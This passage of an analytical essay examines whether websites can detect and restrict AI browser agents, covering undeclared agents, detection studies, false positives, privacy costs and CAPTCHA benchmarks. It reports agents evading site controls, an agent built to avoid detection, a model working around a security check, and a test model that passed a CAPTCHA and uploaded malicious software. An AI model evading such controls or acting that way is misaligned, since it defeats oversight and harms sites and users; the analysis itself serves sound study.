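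If Cloudflare's account is broadly correct, the case supports premises 1 and 4. The customers' rules stopped the declared programs but not the undeclared one. Even on Cloudflare's figures, at least three quarters of the traffic it attributed to Perplexity was declared. The undeclared program appeared when a site refused the declared one, which is when L is highest. Such an operator appears to obey the rules at every site that allows its declared program.

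The evidence on premise 3 points the other way. Cloudflare says that its system scored all the undeclared activity it observed as bot activity, and that the program failed the challenges meant to let people through. So a filter can sometimes detect an undeclared agent. But Cloudflare could count only the activity it had noticed, and this program made millions of requests from addresses unconnected with any customer. A local agent that buys one kettle over the customer's home connection gives a filter far less evidence.

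The dispute also affects how to think about q. Before a service can penalise an operator, it has to recognise the agent and then show whose it is. Cloudflare recognised the agent, but Perplexity contested whose it was. When many operators share one cloud browser, an operator is less likely to be caught than its agent is to be detected.

### Operators with something to lose

One objection is that most operators will declare their agents because they want to work with the same shops and banks for years. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests, Google names its hosted agent, and ChatGPT stopped when Cloudflare's test sites refused it. Companies this large have a lot to lose from a dispute with Amazon or with a firm that filters traffic for millions of sites. Their F is large, so even a modest q should be enough to keep them declaring.

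Even Browserbase, the company at the centre of Perplexity's defence, agrees that agents should declare themselves. In *Billions of agents, one internet*, it says that agents will need to identify themselves if the internet is to stay open, but will do so only if they aren't "indiscriminately harmed" for it. Browserbase sells access to the web for agents, so it naturally wants sites to admit them, but its condition is still an operator's own statement of premise 4.

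Services have begun to reduce that harm. Many users share a declared cloud agent, so a site that wants to stop one abusive user may have to block everybody. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. According to Rijo, sites can now act against a single account behind a shared agent using a Hashed User ID, a scrambled stand-in for that account. He also reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, although the coalition hasn't named its members.

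The objection is convincing for the agents that large operators run in the cloud. It is less convincing for their local agents, which run on users' own computers, are the hardest to detect and tend to go undeclared. There may be an innocent technical reason why they go undeclared, since a signing key is harder to protect on millions of users' computers than in a data centre.

The objection fails altogether for agents that have no established operator. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that people can run downloadable agents on their own hardware, where no company can attach an identifier to them. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is both user and operator, and may have only one account to lose at a shop. Comet falls in between. Its maker, Perplexity, has a brand and investors to protect, and Cloudflare had already publicly delisted it, yet Comet still presented itself as plain Chrome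 in March 2026.

How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. A shop that wants to reduce the load on its servers may solve most of its problem if the five largest operators cooperate. But if a ticket seller wants to stop agents from buying up concert tickets, a few undeclared agents could still take all the good seats while the declared ones obey the limit.

### Limits that no single operator can remove

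The same difficulty arises for people who want to use such limits to keep AI under human control. One developer may train a model to refuse certain actions while another doesn't, and anyone who runs a downloadable model may be able to remove the training. A limit enforced by a bank doesn't depend on what these developers and users do. Chan and colleagues compare training an agent to training a driver, and shared infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. They argue that restricting an agent's interactions correspondingly restricts the harm it can do. The main attraction of a limit that banks, shops and network companies all enforce is that no single operator can remove it.

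That advantage disappears if any operator can get round the limit by sending its agent through a customer's login. The limit is then as voluntary as the developer's own safeguards. An undeclared agent in a customer's session looks like the customer, so it is harder to spot than a car that evades speed cameras by driving without number plates.

Chan and colleagues suggest that agent channels could help contain malicious text that makes each agent it infects pass it on to others. A service could shut its agent channel until the danger had passed and keep serving people through the ordinary site. This would stop every infected agent in the channel, but not those working in customers' sessions. To stop those, the service would have to shut out its customers as well. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a channel would be less effective if few agents used it.

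Limits on declared agents are more useful against accidents. A well-meaning operator will have declared its agent beforehand, so if the agent malfunctions and starts ordering hundreds of kettles, the shop can stop it. But this also requires the agent to stay in the agent channel. Like the Anthropic model that worked around a faulty security check, an agent that is refused there but can use the user's logged-in browser might try that next. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep the agent away from the browser, so the limit would again depend on each operator's precautions.

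## Telling agents from people by browser and behaviour

An agent that doesn't declare itself escapes a shop's limits only if the shop fails to recognise it some other way. South and his co-authors thought it "nearly impossible" to recognise such agents. Several research teams have since measured how well it can be done, and on test websites it was often easy. It is harder for a real shop, because most of its visitors are probably people and it must avoid turning many of them away.

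### What "indistinguishable" means

Whether an agent can be told apart from a person depends on who is observing, which signals they use, and what rate of false positives (people wrongly classified as agents) they tolerate. A local agent may look identical to the customer if a shop checks cookies and network addresses, but very different if the shop's pages record pointer movements. A shop willing to wrongly flag one customer in ten will also catch agents that a shop with a lower tolerance for false positives has to let through.

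However clever a detector is, there is a limit it can't beat. Suppose an observer gets a balanced sample, with half the sessions from agents and half from people, and has to classify each one. The smallest possible share of mistakes is

error = (1 − TV) / 2

TV stands for total variation distance, which measures how much agents and people differ in what the observer can see. Any yes-or-no test of a session gives a yes for some share of agents' sessions and some share of people's sessions. TV is the largest gap between those two shares across all the tests the observer could apply. When TV is 0, agents and people produce every pattern equally often, so even the best detector is wrong half the time. A perfect detector is possible when TV is 1, because no pattern then comes from both agents and people.

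Suppose a shop can see only whether a visitor scrolls to the bottom of the page, which happens in 60% of agents' sessions and 10% of people's (these figures are invented). TV is then 0.5, and the lowest possible error is 25%. The shop reaches that error by flagging everyone who scrolls to the bottom, which misses 40% of the agents and wrongly flags 10% of the people.

Few shops would accept flagging that many customers. For any detector, the share of agents caught minus the share of people wrongly flagged can't exceed TV, so a shop that tolerates 1% false positives could catch at most 51% of these agents. If it had only this signal, it would have to flag a random tenth of the visitors who scroll to the bottom to stay within that 1%, and would catch 6% of the agents.

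The formula assumes a detector that knows exactly how often agents and people produce each pattern. Real detectors have to estimate these frequencies from examples, so they usually do worse. TV can also change suddenly when an operator updates its agent.

### Adding up weak evidence

Weak evidence from single sessions can add up over an account's history. Suppose a signal appears in 50% of agents' sessions and 30% of people's. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, so the best guess from one session is wrong 40% of the time. But over 100 sessions, an agent shows the signal about 50 times and a person about 30. A shop that uses 40 as the cutoff is wrong only about 2% of the time. If the gap were half as large, the shop would need roughly four times as many sessions to do as well.

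A shop is therefore much more likely to detect an agent that orders groceries every week than one that buys concert tickets once through a new account.

The calculation assumes that each session provides independent evidence, which is doubtful because people have habits. A customer who shows the signal in most visits, perhaps because of an unusual mouse, looks more like an agent each time, so more data makes the shop more confident in its mistake. The shop could instead compare each session with the account's past and look for sudden changes. But it would then miss an agent that had run the account from the start, and it might flag a customer whose behaviour changed because of a broken wrist.

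### Browser features and behaviour

Three teams built websites in 2026 to record what visitors reveal. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents, including Comet, Atlas, ChatGPT agent and Claude's Chrome extension. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran six agents 30 times each through a set of test pages, and 30 people went through the same pages on the researchers' laptop. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), a French team sent six agents to sites with various defences and made the human visits itself from two computers.

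Each team then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify each visitor as a person or as a particular agent or other automated tool. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A score is high only when the classifier finds most sessions of each type and is usually right when it names a type. "Connection" covers the network address and the way the browser sets up encryption, and "browser features" include its version, fonts and screen size.

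| | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 students, own computers | 30 people, one laptop | The researchers, two computers |
| Connection | Not tested | 0.74 (encryption only) | 0.79 |
| Browser features | 0.82 | 0.79 (request headers only) | 0.93 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| All combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because each classifier had a different list of visitors to choose from. They also measure how well a classifier tells one agent from another, which a shop that treats all agents alike doesn't need. The browser-feature score of 0.82 in *FP-Agent* is fairly low mainly because Atlas, Claude and an open-source agent called Browser Use had identical features on the same Mac, so the classifier confused them with each other.

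No student's browser matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn that this may be because the students used their own machines. A local agent on a customer's laptop would have that laptop's fonts and screen, so telling agents from people could also be harder than the score suggests.

Behaviour distinguished agents from people much better than browser characteristics did. In *FP-Agent*, the useful differences were in typing, scrolling and pointer movement, and people generally varied more than agents did. Kang and colleagues found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents had almost identical connections and request headers, but their behaviour differed enough to tell them from each other and from people. With behaviour included, the classifier reached 100% accuracy.

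For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude operating Chrome. Their detector recognised the agent by its automation software, which generates clicks and pointer movements differently from a physical mouse. They had hypothesised that the agent's pauses for thought would give it away, but the detector worked just as well without the features designed to capture those pauses. Developers could remove the difference in clicks and movements by changing the software, even if the model stayed the same. The researchers also expect their detector to miss agents that control the computer by other means.

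The same study found that older detectors may fail because they were trained without a category for AI agents. Three of four classifiers trained to sort visitors into people and traditional bots classified between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. After the researchers added a category for AI agents, their classifiers missed no agent sessions.

A detector also needs time. In the Massachusetts study, the F1 score with all signals was only just over 60% after three requests. The combined classifier in *FP-Agent* took about a minute to approach its best result, and the behavioural one took about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished the task. This delay matters more to a publisher, which sends the article with the first page, than to a shop, which can wait until checkout to decide.

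### Recognisable agents that still got in

A site can have enough information to recognise an agent and still let it in. Fayolle and colleagues tested their agents against robots.txt, filters on the user-agent string, CAPTCHAs, a computational puzzle for the browser and Cloudflare's free tools. OpenClaw and Claude's Chrome extension, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence, including two that combined several of these. Yet the team's classifier, which didn't use behaviour, separated all the agents from people almost perfectly.

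The classifier had an advantage over the defences because it had been trained on labelled visits by the same agents. A shop could train one the same way, but it would have to collect examples of every agent and keep them up to date.

Wang's team tested Cloudflare's free bot controls on the *FP-Agent* site. The controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Cloudflare probably didn't detect Manus in the usual sense, since Manus is on its list of verified bots and likely identified itself. This is a poor result for a small site that relies on the free controls, but it doesn't measure the best that Cloudflare can do. The free controls chiefly target crawlers, and the company has since released a product that monitors behaviour.

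Some agents come with a "stealth" mode, which often backfired in the French study. Browser Use's cloud version passed Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's bot filter in its normal mode and failed both in stealth mode. Another tool, Crawl4AI, described its browser with combinations of details rarely seen in real browsers. But part of the effect came from one operator's odd choice of network addresses. In stealth mode, 98% of Browser Use's cloud visits came from data-centre addresses, compared with 2% in normal mode. These disguises were poor, so the result may not hold for better ones.

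The low figure for normal mode also makes data-centre addresses a weaker clue to a cloud agent. Browser Use and Skyvern, both cloud agents, usually reached the test sites through residential connections in dozens of networks, so a shop that looks only for data-centre addresses would miss them. Their encryption settings still helped to identify them, and Fayolle and colleagues found cloud agents easier to recognise overall than local ones. Local agents often had the same encryption settings as a person's browser, so only browser features distinguished them reliably.

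### How far the laboratory results carry

These results contradict the claim that agents are nearly impossible to recognise, at least when the agents are unmodified. They are much weaker evidence of how many real customers a detector would wrongly flag. A detector with a false positive rate of 2% would flag none of 30 people more than half the time, so a perfect score in the Massachusetts study is compatible with a rate that a large shop would find intolerable. The 56 students were a larger group, but all were undergraduates at one university.

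The human samples were also uniform in ways that may have helped the classifiers. When everyone uses the same laptop, a classifier can learn to recognise the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might identify the machine or its network, the F1 score for recognising people from encryption settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while behaviour still gave perfect results. The French study made a fairer comparison by having people and local agents use the same computers. But with only two machines and repeated visits, the classifier could still have learned quirks of how the researchers set up each tool.

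Behaviour depends on the task too. When Wang's team trained the behavioural classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. A behavioural detector that a shop trained on its search pages might therefore perform badly at checkout. Adding browser features brought the score back above 0.93, but the agents ran on the same few machines in training and testing, so those features may help less when an agent runs on a stranger's computer.

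Products have also changed since the tests. OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months. Better models alone don't seem to make agents indistinguishable from people, since the Massachusetts team's agents included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 and still stood out. But the team didn't test whether a classifier trained on one version would recognise the next. *Proof-of-Agentness* (October 2026) still described it as unclear whether agents show patterns distinct from those of people and older bots.

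The biggest gap in this evidence is that most of the agents weren't trying to avoid detection. Choudhary's team did replay recorded human pointer movements through an automated browser, and its detector still caught every session. But in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent to avoid detection, and it got through in 89% of cases on an independent benchmark, although the timing between its actions still differed from people's. The premise that a service can't tell agents from people therefore looks too strong for ordinary agents in late 2026, but much more plausible for agents whose operators work hard to hide them.

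### One million sessions

Even a very accurate detector can flag a lot of people when agents are rare. Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 sessions, and agents account for 2% of them. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

| | Agents | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19,000 | 9,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| All sessions | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

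About a third of the flagged sessions belong to people. On a sample split evenly between people and agents, the same detector would misclassify only 3% of sessions, and about 1% of the sessions it flagged would belong to people. The share is higher at the shop because it has 49 times as many people as agents, so even a small error rate among people produces many false flags.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector classifies 98.9% of the million sessions correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 98%.

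The share of flagged sessions that belong to people depends on how common agents are. If agents made up 10% of sessions, fewer than one in ten flagged sessions would belong to a person, but if they made up 0.2%, more than eight in ten would. A detector could therefore work well on a page that agents visit often and badly on one they seldom use, such as a form for closing an account.

To keep people to no more than one in twenty flagged sessions, the shop would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1% without catching fewer agents. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate was that low, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 people and find that it flagged none of them. None of the three studies tested nearly that many people.

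A detector may be accurate enough to trigger an extra check but not nearly accurate enough to enforce a ban, because the harm from its errors depends on what the shop does next. Asking 9,800 wrongly flagged people to confirm an order on their phones would be a nuisance, and some would give up and buy elsewhere. Cancelling their orders would be much worse, and closing their accounts would be unreasonable.

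### Who bears the errors

A 1% false positive rate is an average, and some customers are more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Mistakes tend to fall on people whose behaviour differs from that of people in the training data, and the same customers may be flagged repeatedly.

Users of assistive technology are especially likely to be mistaken for agents. A blind customer with a screen reader may use the keyboard throughout the shop and never move a pointer. Someone who dictates can enter a complete search phrase at once, and a person who controls the computer with a single switch may produce very regular actions. A detector trained on students with ordinary mice and keyboards could easily classify any of this behaviour as automated. Password managers and remote desktops might cause similar errors with other customers.

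Suppose 2% of a shop's human sessions come from customers who use assistive technology, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of those sessions but only 0.4% of other human sessions. The overall false positive rate is about 1%, but customers who use assistive technology are 75 times as likely as other customers to be flagged on any visit. These figures are invented, because none of the three studies gives an error rate for users of assistive technology. Fayolle and colleagues mention that earlier research raised accessibility concerns about CAPTCHAs that analyse behaviour, but they didn't measure the problem.

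A shop that reports only its average error rate would not notice that its detector wrongly flags disabled customers more often than others. It would need to test the detector with disabled customers and give anyone it flags another way to continue. That alternative would have to use different signals, since a second test of pointer movement would repeat the mistake for a screen-reader user.

### When a person and an agent share a session

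In a mixed session, a person and an agent take turns within one login. A user might sign in, look at a few kettles, ask the agent to order the cheapest one that will arrive by Friday, and then take over again to browse toasters. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, notes that the session and network address stay the same as control of the browser passes between the user and the agent.

Mixed sessions seem to be common in live traffic. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (Lee and Elmore) reports that control often passes from a person to an agent and back. The finding comes from Precursor, Cloudflare's new system for monitoring behaviour, which made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites). Cloudflare doesn't say what share of sessions were mixed or how often Precursor misjudged them, so the figures show that many websites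 use the system but not how well it works.

If a person and an agent both act in a session, classifying the whole session as human or agent will be partly wrong. If the person browses for nine minutes and the agent spends one minute at the checkout, a detector that averages over the whole session will measure mostly human behaviour. A detector that classifies each minute separately has much less evidence for each decision. The Massachusetts result after three requests suggests how hard it could be to classify from so little evidence, since an agent that only completes an order may not make many more requests than that.

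Mixed use also makes an account's history weaker evidence. If an agent handles one session in ten, the signal that appears in 50% of agents' sessions and 30% of people's will appear in 32% of the account's sessions. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, so the shop would need around 10,000 sessions instead of 100, and few people visit a shop that many times.

A shop also has to decide which part of the session its limit covers, because even a perfectly accurate detector can't settle that. An agent could compare forty kettles, fill the basket and enter the address, then leave the user to press the order button. The shop might reasonably accept this under a ban on purchases by agents, because a person placed the order. If the aim was to stop agents from comparing prices, it doesn't matter who placed the order.

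CHEQ found that Claude's Chrome extension left traces in a page that showed when the agent, rather than the person, was in control. Some of these remained after the agent had stopped. A shop could use the traces to label the agent's parts of a session with little guesswork, but they are specific to one product, and an update could remove them.

### The privacy cost of watching behaviour

A shop has to watch the whole session, including the parts in which a person is browsing, to catch an agent that takes over halfway through. Cloudflare began offering a tool that does this, Precursor, on July 13, 2026, according to its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare adds a script to the shop's pages as they pass through its network. The script records pointer movement, keyboard activity and which part of the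 page is active, and regularly sends the data to Cloudflare. Cloudflare then checks whether the signals fit together and updates its estimate as the session goes on.

Cloudflare argues that this extra evidence lets sites interrupt people with fewer unnecessary challenges. Cloudflare also says that the script records the rhythm of typing but not which keys the visitor presses. The company says it evaluates patterns in aggregate and doesn't tie the behavioural signals to user accounts, login identities or lasting profiles.

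These protections matter because behaviour can identify individual people as well as agents. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on more than 150,000 users over two years, which found that a user lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session. Data that a company collects to check whether a visitor is human could therefore also help reveal who they are, even if it doesn't show which keys they pressed.

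CyberInsider points out that such monitoring used to concentrate on login pages and now extends to ordinary browsing. Visitors may not know about it unless the site's privacy notice mentions it. A customer comparing kettles would be monitored because someone else might be using an agent. Cloudflare says that more than 20% of the web uses its network, and InfoQ (2026) quotes a reader who was alarmed that one company was becoming the "arbiter of all things bots". Google and Amazon's cloud business also use behavioural signals to detect bots, so customers can't escape the practice just by avoiding sites that use Cloudflare.

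Looking for particular products also raises a privacy problem. Browsers generally stop websites from listing a visitor's extensions, because such a list can help to track people. CHEQ's method for detecting Claude's extension gets round that protection, and would examine every visitor's browser to find the few that have the extension.

The strongest behavioural detection would need more data than Precursor's stated limits allow. Cloudflare says the data builds up within a session, but weak signals become reliable only when a shop can link many sessions to the same account. To do that, a shop would have to keep a behavioural record of each customer for months. The record would be most useful for customers whose sessions are hardest to classify.

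## CAPTCHAs as a test for a human

A shop can interrupt a customer and ask for proof that a human is using the account, rather than watch the account for months to decide whether an agent is. The usual way is a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites put CAPTCHAs in front of logins, sign-ups and checkouts.

Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and two colleagues described CAPTCHAs in a 2003 paper, *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. A computer generates and marks a test that most people can pass and current programs can't. Passing is therefore evidence that the user is human, provided the task really is easy for people and hard for machines. The inventors knew that programs might eventually learn to pass, but argued that this would at least mean someone had solved a useful problem in AI.

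*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how computers have repeatedly become able to solve CAPTCHAs. The first tests showed distorted text, until neural networks could read it better than people. Websites then asked visitors to pick out objects in photographs, until image recognition software could do that too. Later puzzles required some reasoning, such as rotating an object until it matched another.

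### The puzzle and the score behind it

Many visitors now pass a CAPTCHA without seeing a puzzle. Telegraph India's *Websites no longer trust visitors* explains that a modern CAPTCHA first examines background signals, including pointer movements, typing speed, network address and device details. It lets the visitor through if these look human enough, and may set a puzzle if they look suspicious. When a CAPTCHA works this way, an agent can get through on the hidden risk score alone, without facing a puzzle.

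In July 2025, a Reddit user called logkn posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent using a website to convert a video. The agent reached a Cloudflare box marked "Verify you are human", clicked it and carried on. PC Gamer's article *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* takes its title from the agent's commentary on the click.

The evidence is thin. *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, notes that the story rests on the Reddit screenshots and that nobody had independently verified it. One article listed there reports failed attempts to reproduce the result.

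The screenshots, if genuine, show an agent clicking a box, which any browser agent can do. Cloudflare apparently never set it a puzzle, and ITC.ua reported in a headline that Cloudflare trusted the agent without a CAPTCHA. The hidden score may have failed to detect the agent. Or Cloudflare may have recognised the agent and let it in on purpose, since OpenAI was signing the agent's requests by the following month and Cloudflare used to let in every verified bot by default.

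Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five CAPTCHAs that score visitors without showing a puzzle, including Google's and Cloudflare's, and found significant differences in how well they detected agents. Roundtable makes one of the five, so its ranking may be biased, but a wide spread would fit Fayolle and colleagues' finding that their agents got past some defences and not others.

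Other sites use the puzzle without a score. Some do so because their visitors avoid tracking by switching off JavaScript, the code that lets a page record pointer movements. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) describes a study of such puzzles by two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences. On one type, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven out of ten and took 67 seconds, while GPT-4o and Grok solved one each. A small program with no AI model solved all ten in a fraction of a second. A puzzle that defeats a general-purpose model may therefore still be easy for an agent that can use other software. When the researchers let the models call the program, GPT-4o and Grok solved all ten.

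### How well agents solve the puzzles

In May 2025, AI agents were still poor at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented 225 puzzles of 20 types, leaving out distorted text and simple image recognition because ordinary software could already solve those. People solved 93.3%. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, and most of the others solved 25% or less. Each agent seems to have faced each type only once, so 40% may mean eight puzzles out of 20.

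*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, most of them newer, on a cleaned-up version of the same collection. GPT-5 solved about 60%. The team gave the models images and instructions, not a live web page to operate, so the rise from 40% isn't purely due to better AI. The more useful finding is that results varied widely by type of CAPTCHA. The average model succeeded more than 40% of the time on 11 of the 18 types, mostly ones that required recognising something, but less than 20% of the time on six others, which required precise positions, counting or a correct order.

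The researchers then redesigned one of the easy types to require exact positions and some counting. The best models, which had solved more than 95% of the original puzzles, solved none of the new ones. The researchers also assumed that tools couldn't help a model that had misjudged the picture, so the models' scores would also be an upper limit for agents. The Bern result suggests that this assumption is wrong for at least some puzzles.

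By February 2026, several older types of CAPTCHA no longer blocked leading AI models. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle in a test that asked them to select an animal. On Bingo, a harder test that combined pictures with rules, leading models succeeded 80% to 90% of the time.

The same team designed 27 new types of CAPTCHA, which depend on things like motion, shadows and keeping track of a changing scene. People solved 98.8% of these on the first attempt, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and its run cost more than $3,000. Models set to reason at length could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle.

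Part of that gap comes from how the team chose the puzzles. It kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash failed at least 70% of a trial set and people passed more than 90%, so a low score for Gemini 3 Flash was almost guaranteed. But the other models weren't used in the selection and did about as badly, which suggests that the new types exploited a weakness they shared. One exception was a kind of jigsaw that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60% of the time, though it solved only 3% of the puzzles overall.

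*HLL*, a June 2026 benchmark by Song, Su and colleagues, tested a third possibility, checking how the visitor reached the answer. It has ten types of puzzle that an agent must operate on a page. Eight of them can also require a plausible record of clicks, drags and intermediate steps. The table gives average success rates for the three strongest models.

| | Ten types, answer only | Eight types, answer only | Same eight, answer and process |
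|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 88% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 66% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at finding answers but the worst at producing an acceptable process. Adding the process check lowered its score only from 63% to 60% on a puzzle about rearranging a board, but from 96.5% to zero on one about restoring scrambled tiles. Adding clutter to the page made much less difference, lowering its average across the ten puzzle types only to 79%.

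A process check is a small behavioural detector attached to a puzzle, so a change in the agent's software might defeat it even without a better model. Song and colleagues ran their checks in a simulator and didn't try to reproduce a commercial system, which would also have the network address and other signals.

### The models of late 2026

Newer models have superseded all of these, and the evidence about the newer ones is anecdotal and contradictory. During a security test in which Anthropic's models accidentally had internet access, Mythos 5 tried to register an account at PyPI, a public library of Python software. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the sign-up CAPTCHA stumped it. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*, it failed a test that required typing five letters and another with pictures of crocodiles,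 and was then shown a set of frogs. But it eventually passed and uploaded malicious software that 15 organisations downloaded.

The CAPTCHA delayed the model but didn't stop it, which is what matters for PyPI. Much of the coverage presented the episode as a comic failure. The models in these tests ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so the episode is evidence of what Mythos 5 could do, but not of what a customer's agent would do at a shop.

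In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, security expert Schneier (2026) compares that case with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game that parodies CAPTCHAs. Some levels are hard for people. One reader of Schneier's blog, who had worked in biology for years, got stuck choosing the vegetables. If the reports are true, few ordinary puzzles would stop that model. Schneier finds it "hard to know what to believe right now", which seems fair. Both accounts can be true, since they involve different models and different puzzles.

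Designers can probably still make puzzles that most agents fail for a while, as they did in February 2026 against the best models of the time. But they need to test each new type against every important model and replace it when a model learns to solve it. The record since 2025 suggests that a type may last months rather than years.

### Why a modest success rate is enough

An agent doesn't need to solve most puzzles if it can try again. Suppose it succeeds with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

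1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a CAPTCHA on each attempt (p = 0.4), the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so it gets through within three attempts about 78% of the time. The table applies the formula to success rates from the benchmarks.

| Success per attempt | Within 3 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (GPT-5.2, new puzzles of February 2026) | 17% | 46% |
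| 24% (Claude Opus 4.6 with process checks) | 56% | 94% |
| 40% (o3 in *Open CaptchaWorld*) | 78% | 99% |
| 90% (Claude Opus 4.6, answers only) | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

This is why Liu and colleagues count even a 50% pass rate as a critical failure and want machines' success close to zero.

*COGNITION* uses the same formula and explicitly assumes that attempts are independent. This assumption matters a good deal. A model might always solve four of ten puzzle types and never solve the other six. If the site draws a new type at random after each failure, the model gets through within three attempts 78% of the time, as the formula predicts. If the site repeats the type that the model has just failed, retries don't help and the figure stays at 40%. A drawback of varying the puzzles is that a visitor who fails a hard type may next get an easy one.

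A site can also limit the number of attempts, but people need retries too. At people's 93.3% success rate in *Open CaptchaWorld*, a single-attempt rule would turn away about one person in 15. If failures are independent, allowing three attempts would cut that to about one in 3,000, but it would also let an agent that succeeds 40% of the time pass about 78% of the time.

hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, argues that they reduce the number of attacks by raising an attacker's costs and slowing attacks down. This is a reasonable argument about bulk abuse. For the puzzle types that GPT-5 could solve, *COGNITION* puts the expected cost at under 10 cents per success. Someone opening a million fake accounts might pay up to $100,000, which could make the scheme unprofitable. But 10 cents is too little to deter a user whose agent is buying one kettle.

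### What a pass shows about who is in charge

Even a perfect CAPTCHA, one that every person passed and no machine ever did, would not prove that a person is in charge.

Suppose an agent has put the kettle in the basket, and the shop responds with a puzzle that only a human can solve. The agent asks the user, who solves it in the same browser window. On a typical site, as *COGNITION* describes, the browser then receives a response token and passes it to the shop, which checks with the CAPTCHA provider that it is valid. It is, so the session continues. The user hands control back, and the agent places the order.

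A person did solve the puzzle, and the token correctly records a pass. But the token doesn't show who chose the kettle or who will act next. The shop could move the puzzle to the last step, after the order button, which would at least give the user a chance to look at the order. However, a user who wants to get rid of an interruption may not read the order.

The person who solves the puzzle needn't be the user either. Paid services have long employed people to solve CAPTCHAs for customers' software. *COGNITION* cites earlier measurements in which these services charged between 0.5 and 2 US cents per CAPTCHA and solved 80% to 90% at the first attempt. That is cheaper than many of the AI solutions in the same study. So even when machines couldn't read distorted text, a pass showed only that some person had spent a few seconds on the puzzle.

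A perfect puzzle would still limit volume, because solving it takes a person's time. If each one takes 31 seconds, a person working without a break can solve about 116 an hour. A ticket seller that required one for every order would make it hard to run thousands of agents at once, and a cloud agent working overnight would have to wait until its user woke up. But people buying for themselves would face the same limit. A shop that wants agents to buy nothing would gain little, since a user can quickly solve one puzzle and leave the rest of the errand to the agent. Personhood credentials, digital proofs that their holder is a real and distinct person, would spare people the puzzle, but a user could present one and then hand the session back to the agent, just as they could after solving a puzzle.

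### What operators tell their agents to do

Agent operators have no common rule for handling CAPTCHAs. When OpenAI launched Operator, its first browser agent, in January 2025, it said it had trained the agent to ask the user to take over at a CAPTCHA. This is the handover described above, and the most cautious policy short of abandoning the task. ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025 and, if the Reddit screenshots are genuine, clicked the verification box itself. A checkbox isn't quite a puzzle, so this may not have broken the earlier rule. It is unclear whether OpenAI's agents of late 2026 still follow that rule.

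OpenAI's current cloud browser signs its requests, which lets websites recognise it. If a site recognises the signature and lets the browser in, it doesn't need to ask the browser to prove that it is human, which the browser could only do falsely. Local agents that send no signature can't be recognised this way.

Amazon's terms bar agents from completing CAPTCHAs, which they treat as a way of hiding that the visitor is an agent. An agent that stops and asks the user to step in appears to comply. An agent that follows the rule strictly will stop even at a puzzle it could easily solve, so the puzzle's difficulty doesn't matter. If the operator ignores the rule, only the difficulty can stop the agent, and any given puzzle is getting easier for agents to solve.

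### The cost to people

Harder puzzles take up people's time as well as agents'. In the earlier example of a shop with a million sessions, 980,000 belonged to people. If those sessions made up a month's traffic and each included one of the new puzzles from *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, at 31 seconds per puzzle, the shop's customers would spend more than 8,000 hours that month solving them. About 12,000 of the sessions would include a failed first attempt.

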